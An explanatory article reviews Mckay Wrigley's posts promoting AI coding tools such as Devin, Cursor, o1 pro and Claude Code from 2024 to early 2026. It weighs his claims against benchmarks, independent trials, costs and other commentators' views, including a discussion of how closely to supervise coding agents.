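# Mckay Wrigley's posts on AI coding tools, 2024–2025

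## Who Mckay Wrigley is and what he said about Devin in March 2024

Mckay Wrigley is a software developer and course seller who became known for his X posts and videos about programming with AI. In 2024 and 2025 he recommended first Devin, then the code editor Cursor, then Anthropic's Claude Code, all AI coding tools. He also taught people how to use them, and predicted how fast programmers would become and what would happen to their jobs.

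His best-known program is Chatbot UI, a free chat application that looks much like ChatGPT but lets users choose the model behind it, including models that run on their own computers. Wrigley started it on 11 March 2023 on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. In May 2025 Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, recorded 31,158 stars (GitHub's version of bookmarks) for it, and the count on his profile, mckaywrigley, has since passed 33,000. By May 2025 he seems to have moved on. The code had not changed since 3 August 2024, although he had left a note at the top promising a big update and ending "Be back soon." His profile also lists a program that translates code between programming languages, a question-answering tool for the essays of the investor Paul Graham, and Buildware, an experimental AI coding tool. He had already built a widely used application on top of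 language models when he came to Devin.

In April 2023, a month after Chatbot UI appeared, he wrote a post that welcomed newcomers to code and attacked "gatekeepy" veterans. Newcomers are also likely customers for Takeoff, his teaching company, which sells courses on the tools he praises. Chatbot UI's listed home page is Takeoff's site. On 24 August 2024 he said that 1,056 people were in his Cursor course and offered a launch discount on the next course. On 7 August 2025 he said that he had never taken paid promotions. That statement covers payments from toolmakers, but he still has a financial interest in praising the tools, since a course on Cursor sells better when people believe that Cursor will change their work. His claims may still be true, but they need to be compared with independent measurements.

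The record of what Wrigley said is thin. Many of his posts are readable only as copies on Thread Reader, a service that turns a thread on X into a single web page. The copies cover only some threads, and a long tutorial is more likely to be saved than a passing remark or a correction. The copies also leave out other people's replies, so the absence of objections doesn't show that readers agreed. The record for March 2024 is somewhat fuller because the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted several of Wrigley's exchanges with other X users in a long piece about Devin.

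### From autocomplete to agents

A language model writes code the same way it writes prose. Given some text, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A token is the unit of text that models read and write, roughly three quarters of an English word, and companies bill for model use by the token. Software picks a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats the computation until the function or file is complete. Because the model has trained on a lot of existing code, the likely continuation often works. But this procedure doesn't run the code, so a model can write a call to a nonexistent function just because the name looks plausible.

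The model works from its context, which is the instructions, code, documents and earlier messages available to it while it works, up to a fixed limit. If a program depends on a file outside the context, the model has to guess what is in it.

The tools Wrigley promoted differ mainly in how much they do between one human decision and the next. Suppose a shop's website prints the wrong date on its receipts. With autocomplete, the programmer finds the faulty line and starts typing a correction, and the tool proposes the rest. GitHub Copilot began this way, with suggestions that programmers could accept or ignore, as Shao recounts in *Cognition launches Devin Bots, a persistent software development agent* (2026). In an AI editor such as Cursor, the programmer describes the correction in English, reads the model's proposed edit, and keeps or rejects it. SpaceX bought Cursor's parent company in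 August 2026 in a deal that valued the company, Anysphere, at $60 billion.

A coding agent starts with only the complaint about the receipts. The model writes a command to search the files for the word "receipt". The harness, the software that gives the model tools, files, memory and rules for acting, runs the command and adds the result to the context. The model then issues commands to open a file, change it and run a test. If the test fails, the harness adds the error message to the context and the model tries again. The loop ends when the task is done or the agent stops without finishing it. An agent can catch mistakes that an autocomplete tool would leave for the programmer, but it can also build for hours on a wrong assumption that a person would have spotted early on.

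Agents were a new product in early 2024. According to a summary by the conference organiser AI Engineer, Scott Wu, chief executive of Cognition, which makes Devin, argued in a June 2025 talk that autocomplete had been the only form of AI coding with a real market eighteen months earlier.

### The Devin video and the advice to learn to code

Cognition presented Devin in March 2024. Devin's harness included a command line, a code editor and a web browser. Cognition's launch post, *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer*, reported that Devin could do real jobs from Upwork, a marketplace for freelance work. Hardly anyone could check this claim. The Decoder's *Cognition unveils AI powered software developer Devin for better programming* noted at the time that Cognition was letting in selected developers from a waiting list, and that they described their experiences on X and elsewhere.

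Wrigley had early access to Devin and posted a 27-minute video of himself trying it in March 2024. He called it "the ChatGPT moment for AI agents". ChatGPT had brought language models to a mass audience in late 2022, and he evidently expected the same to happen with agents.

One X user found the demonstrations frightening, wrote that companies would surely choose Devin over humans, and wondered whether it would have been better to study human resources. Wrigley replied, "Learn to code! It makes using Devin even more useful." The reasoning is that someone who can read code will give an agent better instructions and notice when its work is wrong, so coding skill becomes more valuable as agents improve.

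Mowshowitz agreed, but thought this would hold only for a time. He wrote that Devin raises the value of coding until there are so many coders that everything worth coding gets coded, or until the AI can code without a coder. He thought that point was some way off. In the same piece he agreed with a sceptic who put the automation of software engineering at least three to five years away, but added that this was not very many years. Wrigley put no time limit on his advice. The difference matters a good deal to someone choosing a degree, because on Mowshowitz's view the advice could stop being sound early in a forty-year career.

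They differed more sharply over where agents were heading. A commenter under Wrigley's post imagined telling a much stronger agent to "solve cold fusion" and walking away for six months. "Exactly," Wrigley replied. "The mistake people make is assuming it won't improve." Mowshowitz also expected agents to improve, but this worried him. He asked what else someone could type into a terminal if they could type that request. More immediately, he wanted to use Devin but could not see how to give a program a command line and the freedom to run code from anywhere on the internet without endangering his own files and accounts. He suggested using a separate computer with no important passwords on it.

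### Devin under test

Cognition published the first figures in its *SWE-bench technical report* (2024). The report describes a run on SWE-bench, a collection of 2,294 problems that users had reported in popular open-source Python projects. For each problem, the system gets the written report and the project's code as it stood at the time, and has to produce a change. The benchmark then runs the project's own tests, at least one of which failed before the maintainers' fix, and all of them must pass.

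Cognition drew 570 of the problems at random and gave Devin up to 45 minutes for each, with no human help. Devin solved 79, or 13.86%. The best earlier result was 4.80%, from Anthropic's Claude 2, which had been told which files to edit. Without that help, it had solved 1.96%. These comparisons somewhat favor Devin, because the older models wrote out an answer while Devin was designed to run its code and try again. Cognition acknowledged that neither baseline was strictly comparable. In one successful run, Devin added a line exactly as the problem report suggested. The line used a variable that did not exist yet, so the tests failed, and Devin fixed it. In an unsuccessful run, Devin had to add the same option to every dataset in a library and missed two.

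Devin solved 79 of 570 problems, or 13.86%. The Decoder called this result "not outstanding", though much better than those of other models, and pointed out that the comparison lacked newer models such as Claude 3 and GPT-4 Turbo.

Cognition's report includes a side experiment relevant to Wrigley's advice. When Devin was also given the test its change would have to pass, it solved 23% of a sample of 100 problems. Some of that gain is an artefact. For example, one test required an error message whose exact wording nobody could have guessed. But writing a precise test before the code exists is a programmer's skill, and Devin did better when given one, so knowing how to code did make Devin more useful, at least in 2024.

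Independent tests came after Cognition opened Devin to everyone in December 2024. An engineer at the AI company Liquid AI gave it ten tasks on the firm's chat application and spent $212 on usage credits. *Testing Devin* (2024) reports that Devin completed the simplest task and part of another.

*Thoughts On A Month With Devin* (Husain, Flath and Whitaker, 2025), from the AI lab Answer.AI, gives a fuller account. It lists 20 tasks, of which Devin succeeded at 3 and failed at 14, and the team called the other 3 inconclusive. The first task went very well. Devin copied data from a Notion database into a Google spreadsheet in about an hour, with a few minutes of human attention. Whitaker then had it build a planet tracker, using only his phone to direct it. Many failures followed. When asked to put several applications into a single deployment on the hosting service Railway, which does not allow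 this, Devin spent more than a day trying and invented features that Railway lacks. On another task, a team member worked through Devin's code for several hours, gave up, and wrote the feature by hand in about 90 minutes.

Devin's unpredictability bothered the team more than its failures did. It failed at some tasks that resembled its early successes, and nobody could predict which ones. Whitaker concluded that the tasks Devin could manage were so small that he might as well do them himself. Husain and colleagues preferred Cursor, where a developer could correct the model every few minutes, and they used it this way for one job they had abandoned with Devin.

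Answer.AI's twenty tasks are a small sample. The team chose and judged them itself, and several depended on its in-house tools. Even so, the three success rates (14% on the benchmark, 10% at Liquid AI, 15% at Answer.AI) are strikingly close for such different work, though that must be partly luck. It is more telling that two of Answer.AI's three successes were the first things the team tried. If the team had filmed those and stopped, it would have had an honest video as enthusiastic as Wrigley's. A 27-minute trial can show that an agent is able to do something, but not how often it will succeed.

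Practice also helped. The Liquid AI engineer kept the subscription and by April 2025 had learned to expect Devin to finish 30–50% of a job, according to *Thoughts on Devin after four months* (2025). One technique was to break a large function into small pieces that Devin could test one at a time, which again required a programmer's judgement.

### Devin in late 2026

All of these results are now out of date. Cognition reported in *Devin's 2025 Performance Review* that companies had merged hundreds of thousands of Devin's pull requests (proposed changes to a shared body of code) within eighteen months of launch. Cognition rated Devin as senior at understanding code but "junior at execution".

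In November 2026 Cognition launched Devin Bots, which manage teams of Devin agents on projects that last days or weeks. Shao reports that a Bot told to build an Android version of an iPhone app divides up the work, hands the parts to agents and updates the Android app as the iPhone version changes. Cognition's *Meet Devin, your team's autonomous software engineer* explains that Devin now starts its own Windows, Mac and Linux machines and records itself clicking through what it has built. Mowshowitz's separate computer is now standard, with Bots running in the cloud, away from the passwords on engineers' laptops. Citigroup has given Devin to 14,000 engineers. On 3 December Cognition (2026) said that the number of Devin's pull requests merged each day had nearly doubled since September.

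Most of those figures come from the seller, but there is also an outside count in public GitHub data. According to the data behind *Devin*, Amplifying's profile of the product, developers merged 58,822 of the 83,590 pull requests (70.4%) that Devin opened between 24 August and 18 October 2026. This differs from a SWE-bench success rate because people choose which tasks to hand over and can ask for corrections, the data excludes private company code, and a merged change may still be wrong. In Amplifying's sample, a person other than the author had reviewed only 18.3% of the merged requests. Still, 70.4% is much higher than Answer.AI's 3 in 20, and Wrigley was right when he wrote under his own video that people wrongly assume agents will not improve.

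His advice to learn to code has also held up for its first two and a half years, though Mowshowitz's time limit still applies. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), which introduced a harder test in October 2026, described software engineering by agents as "far from solved". Models misread what users want, break unwritten constraints and overlook the later consequences of a change, so people have to step in. Cognition sells the layer between models and engineers, so it profits if models alone are not enough. But the test scores also support its claim, as the leading model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, reached 45.5%. A Devin Bot still messages a human colleague when it gets stuck or needs a decision.

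## Cursor and o1 pro, August 2024 to February 2025

By August 2024 Wrigley had moved from Devin, which still had a waiting list, to Cursor, which anyone could download. He ran it with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model that many programmers then preferred for code, and called the pair "a legit technical cofounder". A technical cofounder is the startup partner who decides how to build the product and builds it. As evidence, Wrigley shared a prompt that he said had produced a working backend in under two minutes. The backend is the part of an application users don't see, mainly the database and the code that reads and changes it.

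Many other people were excited about Cursor that month. Slashdot's *VS Code Fork 'Cursor'*, a digest of press reports with readers' comments, put the company's value at $400 million, and SpaceX paid 150 times as much for it two years later.

### A backend from one prompt

Wrigley's prompt listed the libraries to use and included most of the code the model was supposed to write. Claude put the samples into the right files, adapted them to the project and connected them. Two minutes is a good time for such tedious work, but Wrigley had already made the decisions a startup needs a technical cofounder to make. His prompt was closer to a starter template, a ready-made project with its tools and structure in place, except that Cursor's user could ask for changes in plain English.

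Some Slashdot commenters had a similar complaint about Cursor demonstrations in general. One wrote that programming tools had been able to produce a demo app from a template since about 1990. Another, who had used Cursor for six months and paid for it, called its chat-generated code "marvelously boilerplate" but said it had absolutely saved time. Both can be true, since a lot of programming is boilerplate.

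The sample code also has a security gap in its use of server actions, a feature of the web framework Next.js. A server action is a function that runs on the company's server when a user does something in the browser, such as pressing a delete button. The current Next.js security guide warns that anyone can call an exported server action by sending a request to the server without going through the application's pages. Each action therefore has to check who is calling (authentication) and whether that person may touch this particular record (authorization), but Wrigley's samples make neither check.

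Suppose someone builds a note-taking site on them. The site shows a delete button only beside a user's own notes, so it looks fine in a demonstration. But the delete action takes a note's number and deletes that note without checking who owns it, so a stranger can delete somebody else's note by sending the same request with a different number. Next.js gives each action an encrypted identifier that is hard to guess, but its documentation tells developers not to rely on that. A programmer who knew about the problem could have asked Cursor for the few lines needed to fix each action, but a beginner who trusted the word "working" wouldn't have known to ask.

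The demonstration shows that Cursor could very quickly turn a detailed specification into a connected set of files, but not that Cursor could have written the specification or that the result was safe to release to users.

### The o1 pro workflow

In December 2024 OpenAI released the full version of o1, a reasoning model that works through a problem in text hidden from the user before answering. It also began selling a $200-a-month subscription that included o1 pro mode. According to *Higher Reasoning*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, pro mode processes more tokens to make its answers more accurate.

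Wrigley gave four models a screenshot of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase and asked each to copy the site from a single request, with no follow-up corrections. He was delighted with o1 pro, writing that it had "kind of shocked" him. This was a test of page design, because a screenshot shows a site's appearance but not its trading system.

o1 pro ran only in a chat window, so it could not open a project's files, run a test or see an error message. An X user called Gallabytes, who had got used to Cursor, asked whether people were really pasting all the relevant code into the chat and then pasting the solution back into their editors. Wrigley did paste the code in, but he wrote a small parser to transfer the solution back.

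He began by putting everything into one prompt: the project's rules, its existing code and a list of things to do. The prompt also told o1 pro to answer in XML, a format that labels each piece of text with tags. The instructions for Wrigley's *o1 xml parser* ask for one entry per file, with a short summary, an operation (CREATE, UPDATE or DELETE), the file's location and, unless the file is to go, its complete code. For the shop with the wrong date on its receipts, an entry would look roughly like this:

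```
<file>
  <file_summary>Correct the date on receipts</file_summary>
  <file_operation>UPDATE</file_operation>
  <file_path>/shop/receipt.ts</file_path>
  <file_code> (the whole corrected file) </file_code>
</file>
```

Wrigley then copied the answer into the parser, which had the project's file path on his computer. The parser created, overwrote or deleted each file accordingly. Finally, he used Sonnet in Cursor for any remaining small fixes.

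Even when only one line has to change, asking for the whole file makes the edit easier to apply, because the parser can simply replace the old version with the new one. If a model returns only the changed lines, somebody has to find where they belong. A Slashdot commenter who was building an app with the free version of Claude complained that it tended to write out only the changed parts, so he couldn't paste the code in all at once. But to return a whole file, the model has to reproduce every line that should stay the same, and it may drop or alter one without anybody noticing. A careful user would compare the two versions before going on.

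The single enormous prompt made sense for a related reason. In *o1 isn’t a chat model (and that’s the point)*, Hylak (2025) described subscribing to o1 pro, waiting five minutes for each answer and concluding by the end of the day that it was garbage. He changed his mind when he stopped chatting with it. o1 answered a lazy question as written, whereas with Claude a follow-up question or a quick first answer would show the user what information to add. Hylak advised writing a brief with far more background than seems necessary, describing the result wanted and leaving the method to the model. Used this way, o1 could write whole files in one go, usually without errors, which Hylak thought was its most impressive ability.

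Wrigley did by hand most of what Devin's harness did automatically, with help from his parser at the end. This was worth the trouble only because o1 pro was much better at hard problems than the models that already worked inside an editor. Working this way also limited the size of the project. When OpenAI later opened o1 pro to developers, its context was 200,000 tokens, and the example Wrigley published took up about a third of that.

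### What the example cost

In that example, o1 pro worked through six items on a to-do list and returned 14 files in 5 minutes and 25 seconds. Wrigley counted 64,852 input tokens and 14,740 output tokens, and wrote that it "saved me 2 hours".

Wrigley's subscription covered the request, so he paid nothing extra. He had said that he would pay "a stupid sum of money" per million tokens to use o1 pro through OpenAI's API, the service that lets other programs call a model. In March 2025 OpenAI set the price at $150 per million input tokens and $600 per million output tokens, ten times the price of ordinary o1, according to the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2025). At those prices, Wrigley's input would have cost $9.73 and his output $8.84, about $18.60 together, and eleven such requests would have used up the monthly subscription fee.

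The true figure would have been higher, because OpenAI also charges for hidden reasoning tokens. When Willison had o1 pro draw a pelican on a bicycle, 704 of the 1,552 billed output tokens were reasoning. In a second attempt, 960 of 1,459 were. If Wrigley's request had used reasoning in the same proportions, it would have cost between $26 and $36. But drawing a pelican is a very different task from changing 14 files, so the real cost could be well outside that range.

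Even $36 is cheap for two hours of a programmer's time, but the two-hour figure is weak. Wrigley was estimating how long the work would have taken him by hand, and developers in controlled trials have misjudged this badly. He also didn't say whether he had subtracted the time he spent assembling the prompt and checking 14 files afterwards. His broader claim that o1 pro had "2x'd my output" is weaker still, because he made it after 48 hours of use, when he could have seen the tool's successes but had had hardly any time to find the bugs it introduced.

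Other developers disagreed about whether o1 was worth it. Hylak estimated that the subscription paid for itself if it saved an engineer one or two hours a month. In *Spending Too Much Money on a Coding Agent*, Pike (2025) described a year of coding almost daily with Cursor and Sonnet, and counted o1 among the models that were too expensive and slow for everyday work. Both views can be right if o1 was used for occasional hard jobs, as Mowshowitz used it.

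### Mowshowitz's answer

Mowshowitz's *o1 Turns Pro* (December 2024) is the only direct response to Wrigley on record for these months. It teases Wrigley but is favorable about his method. Mowshowitz introduced him as "always the most impressed person" and later as a "professional impressed person", noting that Wrigley was also impressed with Google's newest model. The serious point behind the joke is that praise from someone who praises every release carries little information about any one of them. Yet Mowshowitz added that this time the praise "does hit a bit different", presumably because Wrigley said that no earlier model had shocked him at its release.

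In Mowshowitz's summary, Wrigley had replaced Composer, the Cursor feature that edits several files from one instruction, with requests to o1 pro, and kept Sonnet for the extras. "This basic idea makes sense," Mowshowitz wrote. He would use o1 pro for a problem that he could hand over in one piece without much context, and Sonnet for small adjustments and cleaner code. If Sonnet kept failing and the programmer was getting very frustrated, it was time to "pull out the bazooka" and return to o1 pro, despite the nuisance of leaving the editor. He thought that most of the pain in programming came at such moments, so a tool that helped only then could still be very valuable. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that almost everyone would be best served by the free or $20 plans, but Mowshowitz disagreed when it came to professional coders.

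Reports from other users in the same piece support this division of labor. One found that Sonnet wrote cleaner code, while o1 avoided subtle errors and handled obscure libraries better. Another preferred Sonnet for programming because its code was easier to maintain. Riley Goodside, known for his experiments with prompts, thought o1 pro solved few problems that were wholly beyond o1. Its main advantage, he thought, was that things that worked half the time on o1 worked 90% of the time on o1 pro. That is a big gain for a workflow like Wrigley's, in which every failure means another five-minute wait and another round of copying.

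Mowshowitz's main reservation was that the copying should not have been necessary. He wrote that putting o1 directly into the editor would be "ten times better" and would probably get him to code a lot more himself.

### Seven subscriptions in six hours

In January 2025, Wrigley claimed that about six hours of AI coding had replaced seven software subscriptions that would have cost him more than $7,500 a year.

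But a subscription also pays for upkeep. The software company installs security fixes, repairs the product when another service changes, and answers the phone when it breaks. After the switch, the customer is responsible for this work. *Investing in Cursor* (Bornstein, Mascorro and colleagues, 2024), the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz's explanation of why it backed the company, observed that developers spend most of their time maintaining, debugging or adjusting code. Wrigley's six hours cover only writing it. The table shows how the first-year saving changes with the upkeep that each of the seven tools needs.

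| Upkeep per tool per month | Total hours in the first year | Saved per hour of work |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | $1,250 |
| 30 minutes | 48 | $156 |
| 1 hour | 90 | $83 |
| 2 hours | 174 | $43 |

A developer who could otherwise earn $100 an hour would break even at about 49 minutes of upkeep per tool per month, and simple tools for one person may need much less. The upkeep figures are assumptions, since Wrigley gave none, and hosting costs would reduce the saving further.

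A better-documented case suggests when such a swap works. The Pragmatic Engineer's *I replaced a $120/year micro-SaaS in 20 minutes with LLM-generated code* describes how a newsletter writer replaced Shoutout, a service that displayed readers' testimonials on his website. He had been sceptical of claims that AI would kill off subscription software. When he found Shoutout's billing page broken, he used OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to build a substitute before customer support had sent him a working link to his invoice. The substitute looked the same to visitors and needed almost no attention afterwards. He said that he had rebuilt only the small part of Shoutout that he used, and that the full service had at least ten times as many features. Payroll software would be harder to replace, because the seller has to keep up with the employment rules of many countries. He also had to correct Codex's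 first attempt at the page layout, which he thought would have taken a non-programmer longer.

Wrigley's seven subscriptions cost an average of over $1,000 a year each, about nine times as much as Shoutout. Perhaps he too was paying for many features and using few. If so, he did save money, but another customer might not be able to drop the same products.

He also told of a friend whose invoicing app had reached $3,000 a month in revenue, an example meant to show that AI coding can create a business as well as cut a bill. To his credit, Wrigley noted that the friend had sold the app to his contacts. The friend already had people who trusted him and whose needs he knew, and AI supplied the part he lacked. Someone without those contacts could build the same app just as quickly and find no buyers. In a warning that month not aimed at Wrigley, Hylak said that o1 would not build an entire subscription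 product without a lot of iteration, despite some "optimistic" demonstrations on Twitter, but that it could build single features in one go, especially simple ones.

### Forecasts about o1 and o3

Wrigley's predictions in these months were bolder than his tutorials. When OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of o1, in September 2024, he forecast a "ChatGPT moment" for agentic coding, in which AI agents do the programming. He had used the same phrase about Devin six months earlier.

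The decisive jump in AI coding came after o1. Mowshowitz wrote in December that he, like many others, had found o1-preview not worth using in most cases. The full o1 was much better, but Wrigley's use of o1 pro was hardly agentic, since a person had to move every file in and out. Pike noticed a change in the spring of 2025, and others put the jump later still. Willison (2026) files posts on the subject under "november-2025-inflection", and in February 2026 he quoted a programmer who considered Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and its successors an order of magnitude better at coding than models only months older. By that reckoning, Wrigley was right about the direction but about fourteen months early. The same programmer complained that it was impossible to say this publicly without sounding like a hype booster. People who announced the jump too early are partly responsible for that.

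OpenAI presented o3, the successor to o1, on 20 December 2024. Wrigley wrote that these were the "early days of the singularity", the hypothetical point after which AI progress becomes too fast for people to follow. He added that nobody without o3 would outcompete someone who had it. Hardly anyone had it then. OpenAI was only starting its safety tests, and outside testers would have to wait weeks.

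In the published results, o3 solved 71.7% of the problems in a version of SWE-bench, and its estimated rating in programming competitions placed it around 175th in the world. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, it raised the best score from 2% to 25%. Mowshowitz, in *o3, Oh My* (2024), which doesn't mention Wrigley, thought that o3 was almost certainly not a human-level general intelligence, though it might plausibly be one at coding. He pointed out that part of the gain came from spending over $1,000 on some tasks, which OpenAI could not do many times. But he also said that readers seemed to be living through a "slow takeoff", a period in which AI speeds up the whole economy over years instead of days. He and Wrigley roughly agreed on how fast things were moving, but Mowshowitz was more frightened, as he had been about Devin. He called for safety testing during training,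 while Wrigley was thinking about who would win in business.

Wrigley's business forecast depended on o3 staying scarce, but by May 2025 OpenAI was selling it through its API at a fifteenth of o1 pro's price, according to Willison. The visible tokens in Wrigley's 14-file request would have cost about $1.24. Once every competitor can buy the same model at that price, companies gain an advantage by choosing the right task and supplying the right context, not by having access to the model. Sully, a developer whom Mowshowitz quoted, had made the point about context on the day o3 was announced, when he wrote that nobody would want to send the wrong information to a model that might cost $2,000 a task.

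## Claude Code and the advice to trust agents, March 2025 to January 2026

In March 2025 a Chinese startup launched Manus, an agent for tasks ranging from research to restaurant bookings. Wrigley posted a demonstration and predicted that within two to three years there would be agents with an IQ above 180, ten times faster and working in swarms of thousands. Agents in a swarm work on a job at the same time and send each other messages. He added that Manus itself would not replace anyone yet.

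Other testers' results that month support the caveat. Belshaw's *It errored out half an hour in* quotes a TechCrunch reporter who asked Manus to order a fried chicken sandwich from a well-rated restaurant nearby. Manus crashed after about ten minutes. On the second try it found a suitable sandwich but could not complete the order or even provide a checkout link. It also failed to book a flight from New York to Japan. According to Xataka On's *Move Over, DeepSeek*, Alexander Doria, co-founder of the AI company Pleias, ran into errors and infinite loops, and The Register got a poor imitation of a Mario game.

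As with Devin, few people could check the demonstrations themselves. The Information reported that two million people were waiting for an invitation. It also reported that Manus ran on Anthropic's models, at an average cost of $2 a task. Mowshowitz conceded on his blog, Don't Worry About the Vase, that Manus wasn't entirely hype, but he saw very little in "that Claude wrapper". "Wrapper" is a dismissive name for a product that adds a harness to somebody else's model.

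The forecast is harder to judge than the caveat. IQ scores rank people against other people, and a score of 180 would be roughly one person in 20 million, which is beyond what tests can reliably measure. IQ also describes agents poorly, since a model can be brilliant at mathematics and still fail at an everyday task such as buying food. The claims about speed and swarms are easier to check, and his timetable for the forecast ends in March 2028.

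### The /onboard command

By July 2025 Wrigley was teaching context engineering, which means choosing and preparing what a model sees before it starts a task. He was now using Claude Code, the coding agent Anthropic had released in February. Users can save a long instruction under a short name and run it by typing a slash and that name. Wrigley's /onboard command has the agent explore the project's code, ask the user questions, and record what it learns in a file for later sessions.

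This helps because using a model doesn't change it. However long an agent spends on a project on Monday, on Tuesday it starts with an empty context and has to find everything out again or guess. For the shop with the wrong date on its receipts, the file might read:

```
Receipts are built in /shop/receipt.ts.
The database stores all times in UTC.
The owner wants the date of payment, not the date of the order.
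```

An agent could work out the first two lines by reading the code, but only the owner knows the third, so the command includes questions. On Tuesday the agent reads three lines instead of forty files, which leaves more of its context for the job. Wrigley had assembled the background for o1 pro by hand in December 2024, and /onboard gave most of that work to the agent.

Other users developed much the same habit. In Interconnects' *Claude Code Hits Different*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert recommended that whenever Claude Code makes a mistake, users add a reminder to CLAUDE.md, a file it reads at the start of each session. He thought this was the beginning of models that feel as if they keep learning. But somebody has to maintain the notes. If the shop moves its receipts to another file and nobody updates the first line, Claude Code will start every later session with outdated information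 and nothing in particular to indicate that it is wrong.

Wrigley attached the figure "10x" to this advice but gave no measurement. A fair test would time an agent on the same tasks with and without the file. Whatever the file contains, the speedup is also limited by the work left to the programmer. Suppose a job takes ten hours, including two spent deciding what to build and checking the result. Even if the agent did the other eight hours' work instantly, the programmer would be only five times as fast. To reach ten times, the deciding and checking would also have to take less time, and much of what Wrigley wrote later that year was about reducing it.

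### The GPT-5 review

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. Wrigley preferred it for chat, but for code he preferred Claude Code with Opus, Anthropic's most capable model at the time. Mowshowitz's joke about the "professional impressed person" fits this review less well than most, because Wrigley compared products and ranked the new one second for the work he taught. That comparison is more informative than another announcement of a turning point would have been.

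He also accused many reviewers of barely using the models they review. He was probably right, since verdicts appear on X so soon after a release, but his own record is mixed. He had praised both Devin and o1 pro after short trials.

### The Opus 4.5 essay

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025. After using it for about two weeks, Wrigley published *My Thoughts on Claude Opus 4.5*, the fullest statement of his views from these years. He argued that every few generations a model makes a new way of working practical, as GPT-4 did for chat, Claude 3.5 Sonnet for code and Opus 4.5 for agents. He compared Opus 4.5 to a Waymo driverless taxi because the user names a destination and it goes there.

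The list omits Devin and o1, which he had earlier hailed as turning points. If agents became reliable only with Opus 4.5, he had announced their arrival twenty months too early with Devin, which the essay doesn't mention.

Wrigley wrote that an agent's harness "matters almost as much as its model". He urged readers to build on the Claude Agent SDK, a kit that lets developers make their own agents with the harness behind Claude Code. Similarly, it seemed to Lambert that Claude Code improved weeks after Opus 4.5 came out, and he suspected that a small change to the product had produced a large gain, "real (or perceived)". A harness can also disappoint even with a good model inside it, as Manus did.

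Several of the essay's techniques are worth explaining, because they bear on how much a person still has to do.

In plan mode, Claude Code reads the project and writes a plan, which the user approves or corrects before the agent edits anything. If a plan for handling receipts would change how the database stores dates, the user can object that the accounts use the same dates. That takes a minute, whereas finding the mistake in finished code might take an afternoon. Wrigley wrote that plan mode makes the agent perform significantly better on complex tasks.

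Best-of-N means asking for several versions of the same feature and keeping the best. Wrigley pointed out that nobody would pay five developers to do this, but with AI it is cheap. If each attempt has a chance *p* of being good, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *N* is good is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, which is 97% for five attempts with *p* at 50%. In practice the gain is smaller, because five attempts by one model tend to repeat the same mistakes. Somebody also has to recognise the good version, and Wrigley suggested having the model explain the tradeoffs and help choose.

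Pseudocode is an outline halfway between English and code. Wrigley sometimes writes it directly into the project, where the real code should go, and lets the agent build from it:

```
for each order paid today:
    take the date from the payment
    convert it to the shop's time zone
    print it at the top of the receipt
```

This sets the order of the steps and leaves the details to the agent. It also suits people who already think like programmers, so his 2024 advice to learn to code still applied.

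Wrigley recommended swarms of agents to adventurous users, starting with a shared file called chatroom.md. Each agent has its own context and can't see what the others are doing. One agent can write in the file that it is changing the receipts code, for example, and the others can read this and leave that code alone. He added that hooks, which are commands the harness runs automatically at set points, become essential for anyone who takes swarms further.

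His advice on compaction was more questionable. When a session fills its context, Claude Code replaces the earlier conversation with a summary. Wrigley told readers to stop worrying about this, saying it now caused only a small drop in performance. A month later Mowshowitz warned that users would lose important context, and he cited one developer who had turned off automatic compaction and restarted his sessions instead. Mowshowitz recommended saving the important parts to files before the context filled, which is the idea behind /onboard.

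When agents failed, Wrigley thought the user was often at fault. He wrote that agents "can still be a 'skill-issue'" and that people should take the time to learn the tools. In May 2025, six months before Wrigley's essay, the developer Steve Krouse had mocked this sort of reasoning in a post that Willison (2025) republished. Krouse, who did not name Wrigley, described "hype coding", in which people are so taken with what is coming next that they lose sight of what is possible today. They scroll through TikTok while armies of agents write their code, and they blame every limitation on a skill issue or expect the next release to fix it.

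Skill does affect results: the Liquid AI engineer got much more out of Devin after four months, and Mowshowitz also thought that skill and configuration clearly made a difference with Claude Code. But if people treat every success as proof that the tool is good and blame the user whenever it fails, no result can count against the tool. Wrigley did concede some limits that were not the user's fault, writing that Opus 4.5 was not a world-class designer and that its ability to operate a computer by sight was not ready for production.

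In January 2026 Mowshowitz quoted a new post in which Wrigley called Claude Code with Opus 4.5 "agi for devs", meaning human-level AI for developers. Mowshowitz warned that Wrigley was "often super excited", but this time Mowshowitz was excited too. He didn't agree that the combination was human-level AI, though he thought people who said so had a point, and he ended by urging readers to "get pretty excited".

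### How closely to watch an agent

Wrigley's most consequential advice in the essay was to give the model harder tasks, let it work for longer and "look over its shoulder less". He said that anyone who never had to scale this back was not trusting the model enough.

That last remark contains a sensible idea, since someone who checks everything and never finds a mistake is probably wasting time. Suppose a check takes *c* minutes, the agent makes a serious mistake with probability *p*, and an unnoticed mistake would take *L* minutes to fix. If the check reliably finds mistakes, it is worth making when *p* × *L* is greater than *c*. A ten-minute check with a 5% chance of a mistake is therefore worth making if the mistake would take more than 200 minutes to fix. If a better model cuts the chance to 1%, the threshold rises to 1,000 minutes. So supervision should fall as models improve. But applying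 the rule requires some idea of *p*, and someone who has stopped checking has no good way to get one.

Many experienced programmers agreed that *p* had fallen. Lambert, who had used coding agents heavily for six to nine months, saw a "meaningful jump" within a few weeks and wrote that, for better or worse, he entirely agreed with the hype. The software engineer and author Martin Fowler dated the change to November 2025. In *November Inflection* (Fowler, 2026), he called Opus 4.5 in Claude Code a key moment and added that the Christmas break gave busy people time to try it. He quoted Adam Tornhill, who wrote his last line of code by hand in late 2025 after almost four decades of programming. Tornhill still ships software, but agents write it under his direction.

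Willison tried Opus 4.5 before its release and credited it with most of the work on a new version of his database tool, which involved changes to 39 files. In a post that Willison (2025) quoted in December, Boris Cherny, the creator of Claude Code, wrote that he had landed 259 pull requests in thirty days and that Claude Code had written every line. Cherny has an obvious interest in the product, and his figures measure how much code he merged, not how good it was. Even so, an experienced engineer could evidently stop typing code altogether.

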